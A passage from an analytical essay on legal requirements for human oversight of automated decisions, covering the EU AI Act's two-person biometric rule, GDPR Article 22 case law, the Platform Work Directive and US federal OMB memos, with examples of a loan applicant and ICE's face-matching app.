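Article 14(5) requires a specific check, whereas the Act otherwise relies on overseers' abilities. It applies to remote biometric identification, which means identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their faces or other features with a database. It does not cover one-to-one checks such as unlocking a phone. The deployer may not act or make a decision based on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified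 and confirmed" it.

Suppose a football club scans the crowd at its gates for banned supporters, assuming data protection law allows this. If the system reports a match, two trained people would each have to compare the images before a steward turned the person away. It would be hard to call the verification separate if the second reviewer merely countersigned the first's conclusion. It is unclear whether the second reviewer may know that conclusion before comparing the images.

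The rule is one of the provider's design duties, so the provider must supply measures to ensure that the deployer follows it. The system might, for example, withhold an alert from the stewards until two people have logged in and confirmed the match. Its log must record who verified the result, when the system was used, which database was searched and what input led to the match. An inspector could therefore check compliance with this rule far more easily than she could check whether a loan officer had been sufficiently aware of automation bias.

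The two-person rule has a large exemption for systems used in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, but the exemption applies only where EU or national law considers the rule disproportionate. A false match in these areas can lead to arrest or deportation, yet each member state can decide that a check by one person, or some other check, is enough.

Even if national law lifts the two-person rule, the police may not base a decision solely on an identification system's output if the decision has an adverse legal effect on a person. Article 5 applies this ban to live identification in public places, which the police may use only for a few purposes, such as finding abduction victims or averting a terrorist attack. Article 26 applies it to identification after the event, for example from stored footage.

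| | Two-person rule, Article 14 | Live identification, Article 5 | Identification after the event, Article 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Any deployer, through the provider's measures | Police | Police |
| What it restricts | Any action or decision based on a match | Decisions with an adverse legal effect | Decisions with an adverse legal effect |
| What it demands | Separate confirmation by two people | A basis beyond the output | A basis beyond the output |
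| Exception | Policing, migration, borders and asylum, if a law considers the rule disproportionate | None | None |
| Applies from | 2 December 2027 | 2 February 2025 | 2 December 2027 |

The bans are weaker than the two-person rule in two ways. First, if one officer compares the photographs or asks for an identity card, that may be enough for a decision not to rest "solely" on the match. Second, stopping a man in the street to question him is an action based on a match, but perhaps not a decision with an adverse legal effect. Unlike the two-person rule, however, the bans have no exceptions.

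Both articles also require somebody outside the investigation to approve the use of the system. For live identification, the police need prior authorisation from a court or an independent authority, or in urgent cases must request it within 24 hours. For identification after the event in the search for a suspect or convicted person, they must request authorisation within 48 hours, except when they are making a first identification of a suspect from objective facts linked to the offence. This is also human involvement, but whoever gives the authorisation decides whether the police may search and does not check whether the face matches.

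### How much oversight is enough?

Outside biometrics, the Act contains hardly any numbers. Suppose the bank refuses 600 applicants a day and assigns three officers to oversee the refusals. If each officer works seven and a half hours without a break, they have two minutes and 15 seconds per applicant. Article 26 does not mention time, unlike Colorado's rules on rebutting the presumption of influence. A regulator could treat time as part of the "necessary support", and I think that is the natural reading for any bank that relies on officers to catch errors. But the Act does not specify whether two minutes is enough.

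The Act also leaves the overseer's skill level open, requiring "necessary" competence but specifying no qualification, examination or minimum hours of training. This is defensible in a law that covers both loan officers and radiologists, but it means the first concrete definition will come from guidance or from a dispute.

The Act also sets no minimum for how often overseers must catch the system's mistakes. Nobody has to declare that rate, although the provider must declare the system's accuracy. Arguably, the provider must at least measure the rate. Article 9 requires tests to ensure that the system meets all the requirements for high-risk systems, including effective oversight, and testers must use metrics and thresholds they have defined in advance. This suggests that the scoring firm should test whether loan officers can spot bad scores, against a pass mark that the firm itself sets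 beforehand.

The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" qualifies all five abilities, and a broad reading of it could seriously weaken the requirement. A provider might argue that loan officers who handle hundreds of small loans don't need to interpret each score. On a narrower reading, the phrase governs how fully the provider must support each ability. A simple model with eight inputs needs less explanation than a complex one, and a stop procedure for a scoring system can be slower than one for a surgical robot. The narrower reading fits the article better, because the first paragraph requires effective oversight without that qualification. A provider that left out an ability would have to explain how the bank could oversee the system effectively without it.

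McClune (2026) complained in *AI’s human in the loop means you*, an opinion piece for The Next Web, that nobody says how to carry out the oversight duty, how to enforce it or who the person is. She is largely right about the method and the person, since the deployer chooses the overseer and, within the provider's instructions, works out how to do the job. Her complaint about enforcement goes too far, because the Act names enforcers and provides for fines, though a standard that nobody has yet defined will be difficult to enforce.

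### What Spain's supervisor and the draft standard add

Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has gone furthest towards filling the gap. Its guide to human oversight (AESIA, 2025), last revised on 10 December 2025, came out of a Spanish pilot in which companies worked with regulators on complying with the Act. The guide is not binding, and AESIA planned to update it once the Digital Omnibus had passed.

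In its guide, AESIA usually recommends a human in the loop for high-risk uses, even when the system takes many actions. It advises against having a person step in only afterwards, because harm to someone's rights may be difficult to reverse. This advice is considerably stricter than Article 14, which lets a bank's system refuse applicants while staff only monitor it. The deployer still chooses the type of oversight, but AESIA expects a document explaining the choice.

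Its most useful proposal is a "forced error" mode. The provider builds in a function that deliberately produces some wrong outputs, and the deployer uses it to check whether the overseers notice them. In AESIA's example of an insulin pump, the system proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor has to mark it as wrong and give the right one. In another example, the system suggests a welfare payment that does not fit a family's income and needs. The bank could do the same with scores. If it planted 50 bad scores and its officers caught 20, it would know that they were missing most errors of that kind.

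AESIA would allow this mode only in test environments, since a planted error in live use could become a real one. That is a sensible precaution, but officers who know they are being tested will probably look harder than they do on an ordinary afternoon. The results would then flatter them. AESIA also sets no pass mark, so 20 out of 50 is evidence for a regulator to argue about and not automatically a failure. (Research on how often overseers catch errors comes later.)

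In the guide, AESIA also wants the system to record both its recommendation and the responsible person's final decision, which would address the gap in the log. In the nurse's case, the log would show the recommended refusal and the loan. An inspector could then calculate how often officers depart from the system's recommendations, although a low rate might mean either a good model or inattentive officers.

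AESIA lists 32 items of documentation, divided between provider and deployer. Many are manuals and requirements documents for the Act's other articles, and a small lender might reasonably wonder whether writing them will improve anyone's judgment. The forced-error results and the paired records seem more useful than most of the others because they show what people did.

A European standard should eventually give providers firmer guidance. AESIA identifies the draft as *prEN 18229-1*, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight, and said in December 2025 that it was still under development. If the Commission publishes a reference to the finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, systems that follow it will be presumed to meet the requirements it covers. Standards are voluntary, but a provider that doesn't follow this one will have to show by other means that its system complies.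 The people who write the standard therefore have considerable influence over what "effectively" means for human oversight.

The Commission must also issue guidelines on the provider's requirements and, since the Omnibus, on the deployer's duties in Article 26. The amended text sets no deadline for them. These guidelines may be the best chance of an answer, for banks as well as software firms, on how much time and competence human overseers need.

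### Fines, enforcers and dates

National market surveillance authorities enforce most of these duties. For a bank's lending, the authority is normally the financial supervisor. The Omnibus made the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, solely responsible for supervising many systems whose provider also developed the general-purpose AI model they run on, such as a large language model. If the scoring firm had built its product on its own general-purpose model, the AI Office would supervise the firm while the national authority supervised the bank. The AI Office can impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily income or turnover for each day it fails to comply with certain orders.

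Under Article 99, a provider or deployer that breaches the duties described here can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A bank with a turnover of €2 billion could pay up to €60 million. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is the lower of the two figures, and the Omnibus extended this to "small mid-caps". Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes these as firms with fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of no more than €150 million or a balance sheet of no more than €129 million. A scoring firm of that kind with a turnover of €100 million would face a fine of at most €3 million. Breaching the prohibitions in Article 5 carries a higher maximum of €35 million or 7% of turnover.

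The list of breaches that carry a maximum fine of €15 million includes breaches of Article 26 but not of Article 27. Penalties for a missing impact assessment therefore depend mainly on national law and may differ between countries.

These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus, which entered into force six days before that date, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. The European Union attributed the delay to late standards and guidance and the slow appointment of national authorities. The Commission had proposed tying the start date to the availability of standards, with December 2027 as the latest date for Annex III, according to *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) by Leaseurope, a federation of leasing companies. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates, so the duties will begin even if the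 standard on oversight is still a draft.

Guides written before July, including the IAPP article and one by Agent Liability EU, still tell deployers to prepare for August 2026. That date no longer applies to the oversight duties, but the Article 5 prohibitions and the AI literacy duty are already in force.

For regulated products, Article 14 may apply less widely than the Act's first version implied. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where it can limit requirements, including those on oversight, because product-safety law already gives equivalent protection. The Omnibus also stopped these rules from applying directly to machinery. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the EU's machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

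Older systems may remain exempt for much longer. The Act will cover a high-risk system that was already on the market before the new date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A provider that sold even one unit before that date can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, but there is no such deadline for private lenders. If the scoring firm sells its first copy in November 2027, the bank could still be using the system in 2032 with no duty under the Act to appoint anyone to oversee it. The Omnibus does not specify whether retraining the same model on newer loans would count as a significant design change.

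## When does EU law reserve a decision for a person?

Even when the AI Act applies in full, it does not give the nurse who scored 34 the right to have a person decide on her loan. Articles 14 and 26 require that someone at the bank be able to overrule the software, but they do not require anyone to open her application. If the bank lets the system refuse everyone below 40, the Act entitles her only to an explanation.

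That entitlement is in Article 86. It covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of an Annex III system, other than one for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The bank then has to explain what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were, but Article 86 does not oblige it to reconsider. An explanation could still help the nurse. If she learns that the bank rejected her application because of her short credit history, she can look for a lender that gives more weight to payslips. Because Article 86 depends on a system's high-risk status, it will probably have little effect before December 2027.

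Other EU laws do sometimes require a person to make or reconsider a decision. The broadest is the GDPR, and stricter rules apply to air passenger records and work through apps.

### Article 22 of the GDPR, step by step

Suppose that nobody at the bank reads the nurse's application and the software refuses it. Article 22 then raises four questions:

1. Does the decision have legal or similarly significant effects? The refusal of a loan does. An automated choice of which advertisement to show her usually does not.
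2. Does it rest solely on automated processing? Here it does. If an officer had weighed her payslips and decided, Article 22 would not apply.
3. Is there an exception? The bank may decide by software alone if this is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with her, if EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards, or if she has explicitly consented.
4. What can she demand if an exception applies? Under the contract and consent exceptions, she can at least obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. Under the second exception, the authorising law has to supply the safeguards, and the CJEU has read these as including human intervention too.

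Stricter conditions apply if the decision uses sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin.

The CJEU has held that Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits such decisions in principle, so it protects the nurse whether or not she objects. The article's wording, a "right not to be subject" to such decisions, might suggest that she has to object first, and Norway treated the older directive that way.

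European data protection regulators explained when the exceptions apply in joint guidelines on automated decisions, published in 2017 and revised in February 2018. They said automation is not "necessary" for a contract if the organisation could reach the same goal by other effective means that intrude less on privacy. They accepted that sheer volume can make routine human involvement impractical. For example, an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one job may need software to draw up a shortlist. Consent must be freely given, which a bank would struggle to show if it turned away everyone who refused.

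If the bank shows that an exception applies, a person gets involved only after the nurse has been refused, and only if she asks. For most loan applicants, Article 22 therefore works more like a right of appeal than the right to a human decision it is often said to be.

### A token gesture does not count

A bank could try to avoid these rules by having an employee click "confirm" on every refusal. In their guidelines, the regulators warned organisations against fabricating human involvement in this way. Oversight must be meaningful, "rather than just a token gesture", and the person responsible must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The regulators applied much the same standard to anyone reviewing a decision after a complaint, who must also consider any new information the applicant provides. California's three conditions for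 human involvement closely resemble this test.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied the idea to Uber in April 2023. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts after its software detected signs of fraud, and argued that employees on its risk team had reviewed the cases. The court found that Uber had not shown that the employees' role was much more than symbolic, so it treated the decisions as solely automated. Uber had to produce evidence of what its staff had done, and Colorado's Attorney General has now put roughly the same burden on employers.

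Under the guidelines, organisations should record in their data protection impact assessment how far people are involved and at what stage. The guidelines do not specify how long a review should take or how often a reviewer should disagree with the machine. A bank that wrote "an officer reviews every refusal" in its assessment would find that statement hard to defend if its logs showed reviews of four seconds.

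### When the score is the decision

Article 22 seemed to leave a gap when two firms shared a decision. In *OQ v Land Hessen*, the credit agency SCHUFA could say it had only supplied a score, while the lender could say its staff had made the decision.

On 7 December 2023, the CJEU closed this gap by ruling that calculating a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if a third party "draws strongly" on the score to make, carry out or end a contract with the person. It reasoned that "decision" is a broad term that can include calculating a score, and that the calculation was automated. The German court had also found that a bank refused the loan in almost all cases in which the score was too low, so the score had largely determined the outcome before anyone at the bank became involved.

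To detect whether a person's role is only nominal, the guidelines look at the officer's authority and what she read, whereas the CJEU relied on a pattern across many applications. A regulator can establish that pattern from a bank's records without knowing what any officer was thinking. But the pattern is not conclusive, because a careful officer and a good score will often agree. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce raised this objection to Colorado's draft rules.

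The CJEU set no threshold for "draws strongly", and an agency's duties now depend on how its customers use its scores. If one bank refuses nearly everyone below 40 and another treats the score as one factor among six, the same score may be a decision only at the first bank. The agency also has to find an exception. It usually has no contract with the borrower, so it would need her explicit consent or a law that authorises scoring. The German court that referred the case seriously doubted that Germany's provision on scoring was compatible with the GDPR, and the CJEU left the question to that court.

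It is also unclear how much human intervention at the agency would help. An employee there could correct a wrong entry in the nurse's file or question whether the model suits recent immigrants, but could not grant her the loan. She might need someone at the agency to reconsider the score and someone at the bank to reconsider the refusal.

### An explanation good enough to contest

A person has to know what was wrong with a score before they can challenge it. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025, the CJEU considered how much the scorer must disclose. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit check rated her too great a risk. She asked Dun & Bradstreet, which ran the check, how it had reached that result.

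The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The CJEU held that the firm must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step of the calculation would be enough. The court suggested that the firm might tell her how far different data would have changed the result. The nurse, for example, might learn that two years of local credit history would have raised her score from 34 to 47. She could then send the bank her repayment records from abroad, giving the person who reconsidered her case relevant evidence to consider.

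SCHUFA had refused to disclose its factors and weights, arguing that they were trade secrets. After *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a firm that makes this argument has to give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the firm's interests against the applicant's. National law cannot bar disclosure in every case that involves a trade secret.

So the nurse can already demand an explanation of a solely automated refusal. Article 86 of the AI Act will mainly help people whose case falls outside Article 22 of the GDPR because an official or loan officer made the decision with the software's help.

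### Air passengers: a review before anyone acts

Instead of the GDPR, a parallel EU directive from 2016 governs police work. It bars the police from making solely automated decisions that have adverse legal effects or significantly affect people, unless a law authorises such decisions with safeguards that include human intervention. For air travel, EU lawmakers went further and required a person to be involved before a decision is made.

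Under the Passenger Name Record Directive, also from 2016, airlines send booking data to a national unit. To identify people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime, the unit compares the data by computer with police databases and preset risk criteria. A member of the unit's staff must review each match individually, by non-automated means, before the unit passes it to the police or another authority.

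The CJEU ruled on 21 June 2022 in *Ligue des droits humains*, a case that a Belgian human rights group brought against Belgium's version of these rules. It upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly, and it relied on the individual review as one of the safeguards. The automated system uses unverified booking data and criteria that can only suggest a risk, so it inevitably makes mistakes. According to European Commission figures that the CJEU cited, reviewers in 2018 and 2019 found the match to be wrong for at least five out of every six people identified. Without the review, those people would have come to the attention of the police for no good reason.

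Good software can still produce a high share of false matches. Suppose that one passenger in 10,000 is a suspect, and that a system catches 90% of suspects and wrongly flags one innocent passenger in 1,000. Among a million passengers, it would flag 90 of the 100 suspects and about 1,000 innocent people, so more than nine in ten matches would be wrong. Any search for very rare people in a large group tends to have this problem, and better software reduces it only slowly.

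The CJEU also held that member states must give reviewers clear rules and objective criteria for deciding whether a match points to someone who may be involved in serious crime, and that the unit must document the review so that others can check its lawfulness. If the reviewer's result differs from the computer's, the authorities must give preference to the reviewer's. The AI Act has no equivalent of this last rule. Under Article 14, an overseer must be able to override the system, but her view has no special legal weight.

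The CJEU also ruled out self-learning systems that can change the assessment criteria or their weights without human intervention. If nobody could work out why the system had flagged a passenger, the reviewer would have little to check, and the passenger could hardly challenge the result in court.

The fact that reviewers rejected five in six matches is good evidence that human review can change outcomes on a large scale. It is weaker evidence of accuracy, because some of the people they cleared may have been genuine suspects. The figure also excludes suspects the computer missed, since reviewers saw only the people it had flagged. The task was also unusually favourable to human review. Many false matches presumably involved things a person can check, such as a shared name, whereas a loan officer has no second database that shows who will repay.

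### Platform workers: a person must close the account

The 2024 Platform Work Directive contains EU law's clearest requirement for a human decision. It covers people who find work through apps, such as couriers and taxi drivers, whether employed or self-employed. About 43 million people in the EU do such work (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). Platforms use algorithms to hire them, assign their tasks, set their pay and dismiss them.

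Article 10(5) provides that any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's contract or account, or any other equally detrimental decision, "shall be taken by a human being". For less drastic decisions, the directive relies on explanation and review.

| Decision about a courier | Must a person take it? | What the courier can demand |
|---|---|---|
| Suspending or closing his account, or something equally harmful | Yes | Written reasons and a review |
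| Refusing to pay him for completed work | Only if the harm is equivalent | Written reasons and a review |
| Assigning deliveries or setting the price of each one | No | An explanation and a review |

Suspicion of fraud might arise when a courier's phone reports him in two places at once and the platform's software flags him. Under the GDPR, the platform might argue that it needs automatic suspensions to perform its contracts. If that argument succeeded, he could have a person review the suspension only afterwards. The directive removes that argument and has no exception for consent, so a person must decide before the app locks him out. The platform must give him written reasons by the day the suspension takes effect, and a contact person to discuss the facts with. If he asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to send a reasoned written reply. If the decision infringed his rights, the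 platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, compensate him.

If a thief takes over a courier's account on a Saturday night, the platform apparently cannot let software block it automatically and has to keep somebody on duty. That seems reasonable if the alternative is that an honest courier loses his income for a weekend, but the expense will be a greater burden for a small platform than for Uber.

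The directive also lets software recommend the suspension. It does not define what it means for a person to "take" the decision, so a manager who approves 200 suspensions an hour might claim to have taken every one. A court would probably ask the same questions that the Amsterdam judges asked about Uber's risk team. Such managers might be more willing to override the software because the platform must give the people who oversee its systems the authority to do so, and may not dismiss or punish them for using it. The AI Act does not give a bank's loan officers this protection.

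Most couriers cannot yet rely on any of this. Unlike the GDPR, a directive generally binds private companies only once each country has passed its own law. The deadline for doing so was 2 December 2026. Stawiska (2026) reported the next day, in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*, that all but four of the 27 member states had missed it. Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*, lists the four as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. About ten others had finished consulting employers and unions or had published work plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had already met parts of the directive. A day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli had counted only three countries, without Lithuania.

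The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) reported that the European Commission had urged the remaining member states to act "swiftly, fully and effectively". Until they do, a courier in France or Germany who loses his account because of an algorithm's decision has to rely on Article 22 of the GDPR, which has exceptions.

### The plan to rewrite Article 22

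Article 22 may change. On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending it in the Digital Omnibus, a bill on data and privacy law that is separate from the AI omnibus adopted in July 2026. Article 22 currently gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, with three exceptions. Under the proposal, it would instead state that organisations may make such decisions, but only under the same three exceptions. The proposal would also allow an automated decision to count as "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it.

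The Commission argued that its approach would provide legal certainty, and that argument has some force for the contract exception. A person could decide almost any loan application, given enough time. If that possibility alone made automation unnecessary, the exception would cover almost nothing, which lawmakers presumably didn't intend. Applicants would also keep the right to human intervention after an automated decision.

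Opponents focused on the first point. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a position paper from the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission wanted to abandon a general ban and make automated decisions easier. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, also criticised the move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The wording could matter in borderline cases, because courts tend to read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly. But the list of permitted decisions would have stayed the same, so this part of the change was probably smaller than critics feared.

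The contract clause would make more difference to the nurse. At present she can argue that the bank doesn't need software to refuse people with short credit histories, because an officer could read their applications. Under the proposal, the bank could reply that it doesn't matter whether an officer is available. She would still get a person to consider her case, but only if she complained after the refusal.

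Another part of the bill could affect how workers prove that no person was involved. Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, an article on a study by the European Trade Union Institute, noted that Uber drivers have used requests for their personal data to defend their rights at work. The Commission wanted to let organisations refuse requests that abuse the right of access for purposes other than data protection. A platform might try to use that rule to refuse a driver who wants the data to contest his dismissal. According to the study, the bill would weaken the data protection rights of all workers in the EU.

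The member states' governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, were wary from the start. In March 2026, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed a compromise text that appeared to drop the restructuring of Article 22. Agence Europe's *EU Council effectively kills proposed revision of GDPR* went further, judging that the compromise removed all substance from the Commission's plan. For Article 22 that judgment was premature, because the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft dated 21 May, again amended it. The draft restored the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, but its preamble kept the Commission's point that a bank may automate a decision that a person could also have made. It added that an organisation with several equally effective automated methods should choose the less intrusive one, but this gives no preference to a decision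 made by a person.

Supporters of reform disliked the Council's approach for the opposite reason. *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), on the law and economics blog Truth on the Market, complained that the governments were trimming the binding text and lengthening the preamble, which would leave more to the regulators, whose strict readings had made reform necessary. The complaint was about the data reforms in general, but it fits Article 22 well because a preamble guides interpretation and does not bind anyone by itself.

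After the May draft, the governments' ambassadors agreed a negotiating position on the whole bill on 21 October 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against, according to Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. The European Parliament has not yet settled its own position, though Rudl expected it to do so in February. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*. Negotiations on a final text can begin only once Parliament has a position. In the meantime Article 22 applies unchanged, and a bank that wants software to refuse the nurse's application still has to show why no loan officer could have read it.

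## What has the US federal government required of civilian uses?

No federal law entitles someone who applies to an American bank to have a person read the application. Federal rules on human oversight mostly bind the government itself. Presidents have issued orders on how agencies may use AI, and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises the agencies, has turned those orders into detailed memos. The memos cover software that helps agencies stop disability payments or select immigrants for arrest. Members of Congress have proposed similar duties for banks and employers, but those bills have not become law. Some states have passed their own laws in the absence of federal ones, and President Trump wants Congress to override many of them.

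### Three orders and two memos

In December 2020, Trump signed Executive Order 13960, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Government* (2020). One of its principles required agencies to ensure that "human roles and responsibilities are clearly defined, understood, and appropriately assigned". An agency could comply by assigning a person only to maintain the software. The order's most lasting product was the inventory, a list of AI uses that each agency must publish every year. Congress later made the annual inventory a statutory duty, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026).

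President Biden's Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) led to much firmer rules. OMB's memo *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as M-24-10, gave agencies until 1 December 2024 to apply minimum practices to their riskiest AI or stop using it.

Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2025). On 23 January, he signed Executive Order 14179 to promote American dominance in AI. OMB's memo M-24-10 stayed in force until 3 April, when OMB replaced it with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025).

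M-25-21 still requires agencies to follow the principles of the 2020 order, and it also covers independent regulators, which that order left out. Its safeguards do not apply to intelligence agencies, and separate policies govern AI in national security systems. OMB also specified that the memo creates no rights for the public, so someone who never got a promised review would need another legal basis, such as constitutional due process, to sue the agency.

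### What survived the change of administration

The two memos cover much the same ground. The table compares what they require of staff and what they offer the people affected.

| | M-24-10 (Biden, 2024) | M-25-21 (Trump, 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | Identify decisions that AI may not take without additional human oversight | Ensure oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases" |
| Fail-safe | Required where a person cannot intervene immediately | Required when practicable and consistent with existing agency practices |
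| Operator training | Periodic and specific to the system; must combat problems such as automation bias | Periodic and specific to the system; no mention of automation bias |
| Telling people about an adverse decision | Required, with a way to contact the agency | No such requirement |
| Human review | Timely human consideration of appeals, where practicable | Timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate |
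| Opting out in favour of a person | Required where practicable, with exceptions for fraud, cybersecurity and criminal investigations | No general right |

Suppose software at a benefits agency flags a disabled man's payments as probable fraud. Neither M-24-10 nor M-25-21 requires a caseworker to confirm the flag before the payments stop. M-24-10 did require the agency to determine in advance whether the software could make that decision alone. M-25-21 has no such requirement, so an auditor has less to check the agency against.

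The fail-safe rule is now broader but weaker. In M-24-10, it covered cases where a person could not intervene. Both memos give the example of a safety mechanism that must act immediately, where waiting for approval would defeat the purpose. M-25-21 applies the rule whether or not a person can intervene, but only "when practicable". For the disabled man, a sensible fail-safe might be to continue his payments until a caseworker has looked at the file.

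M-25-21 drops M-24-10's opt-outs but keeps human review and extends it to every high-impact use. M-24-10 offered human review only for AI that affected people's rights, not for AI that affected only their safety. *Who Governs Government AI?*, a March 2026 comparison of the memos by Langevin of the Federation of American Scientists, correctly describes the loss of opt-outs but also describes human review as having been narrowed to appeals.

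The loss of individual notice seems more serious to me than the changed wording on appeals. The disabled man would soon notice his payments had stopped, and he could appeal. But if nobody tells him that software flagged him, he won't know to ask what data it used or whether it confused him with someone else.

The opt-out was the only one of these protections that let people avoid an AI system before it affected them. The IAPP reported that officials presenting M-24-10 suggested air travellers might decline a face scan without being delayed. The 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights also includes an opt-out. M-25-21 keeps it only for pilot programmes, where people should be able to opt out "when possible".

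Quinn Anex-Ries, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an advocacy group, thought the Trump administration had largely kept the earlier risk practices. That seems fair for testing, impact assessments, monitoring and training, which concern how an agency manages its software, but the administration made larger cuts to protections for the people affected by that software.

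### How a use becomes high-impact

All these safeguards apply only to "high-impact" AI, a label that replaced Biden's two categories of "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI. Under M-25-21, AI is high-impact if an agency uses its output as a "principal basis" for decisions or actions that have legal force or make a significant difference to matters such as civil rights, access to government services, or health and safety. An agency classifies a use in three steps:

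1. It checks the use against 15 categories that OMB presumes to be high-impact. They include face matching by police, risk assessments of foreign nationals, decisions on benefits and pre-employment screening.
2. If the use is on the list, an official can still determine that the output is not really a principal basis for any such decision. The official has to notify the agency's chief AI officer in writing.
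3. If the use remains high-impact, the agency must follow the minimum practices, obtain a waiver, run the use as a limited pilot, or stop.

OMB specified that AI can qualify as high-impact with or without human oversight, so a person's involvement does not automatically exclude a use. But officials can still use the phrase "principal basis" to argue that it does. If a caseworker weighs the software's flag against bank statements and a phone call, an official can say that the flag was only one input. Colorado's law is harder to avoid because its threshold is much lower. The federal test is closer to New York City's.

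In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management, which sets federal hiring policy, advised that AI supporting the evaluation of job applicants is probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). Pre-employment screening is on OMB's list of uses presumed to be high-impact, so the advice presumably depends on a distinction between supporting an evaluation and being its principal basis. A recruiter working from a ranked list of 87 applications might find that distinction hard to apply.

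OMB has also made it easier to take a use off the list. Under M-24-10, only the chief AI officer could do this, after a documented risk assessment, and had to report it to OMB within 30 days. Under M-25-21, any "appropriate" official can make the determination, and the chief AI officer sends OMB the paperwork on request. The agency must normally publish a summary with its reasons. Easier removal may matter more than any row in the table, because a use that is not high-impact is exempt from all the minimum practices.

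### Waivers and pilots

Only the chief AI officer can waive a minimum practice. The officer must find in writing, based on a risk assessment of the particular system, that following the practice would increase risks overall or "create an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and certify each year that it is still valid. The test has the same wording as the one in Biden's memo, although Langevin considered this standard more permissive than Biden's.

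The exemption for pilots is new. A pilot has to be limited in scale and duration, and the chief AI officer has to certify and track it. Agencies should still apply the minimum practices where practicable. The exemption makes sense for an untried tool, because an agency can hardly test how software performs in real conditions without using it somewhere. It is less convincing for a tool that has already been in full use.

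A Department of Homeland Security (DHS) directive, in force since September 2026, goes further by letting the department's chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including its bans on certain uses (FedScoop, *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*, 2026). Tom Bowman of CDT objected that a rule with "its own off switch" is no rule at all. Waivers must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so OMB's minimum practices should still apply. The greater risk is to protections found only in the directive, such as its ban on improper large-scale surveillance.

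### A face scan in the street

Mobile Fortify, a phone app, shows how these steps work in practice. An officer of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of DHS, uses it to photograph a person or take their fingerprints. The app sends the images to matching systems run by Customs and Border Protection (CBP), also part of DHS, to identify the person. Officers began using it in May 2025.

**Classification.** DHS listed the app as high-impact. It could hardly have done otherwise, since OMB's presumed list includes face matching in law enforcement.

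In January 2026, eight months after the launch, DHS still listed ICE's pre-deployment testing, impact assessment, independent review, fail-safe and appeal process as "in-progress". M-25-21 requires an impact assessment before an agency deploys a high-impact use. But it also gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to document that they were following the minimum practices, so DHS could argue that the deadline had not yet passed.

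Agencies had to stop any high-impact use that did not comply after 3 April. DHS published no update by the deadline. In an entry dated 12 June, it listed the app as still deployed and stated that "sufficient monitoring protocols" were in place (EconoTimes, *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain*, 2026). The entry gave no monitoring results or error rate. ICE stated that it does not own, train, test or evaluate the matching models, so it depends on CBP to know how often they are wrong.

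In a joint letter, EPIC (2025) and other groups quoted a DHS policy that forbids using face recognition as the "sole basis" for enforcement, and accused ICE of treating a match as a "definitive determination" of immigration status. If the groups are right, the officer holding the phone is only nominally a human in the loop. M-25-21 does not require a second person to compare the photographs, and even a prompt appeal comes after someone has spent time in detention.

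DHS treated two other ICE tools differently from each other, although officers made the final decisions with both. Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting for Enforcement (ELITE), a tool from the software company Palantir, extracts addresses from records such as warrants to help officers find people. DHS determined it was not high-impact, because it produces only addresses and officers check the leads before acting.

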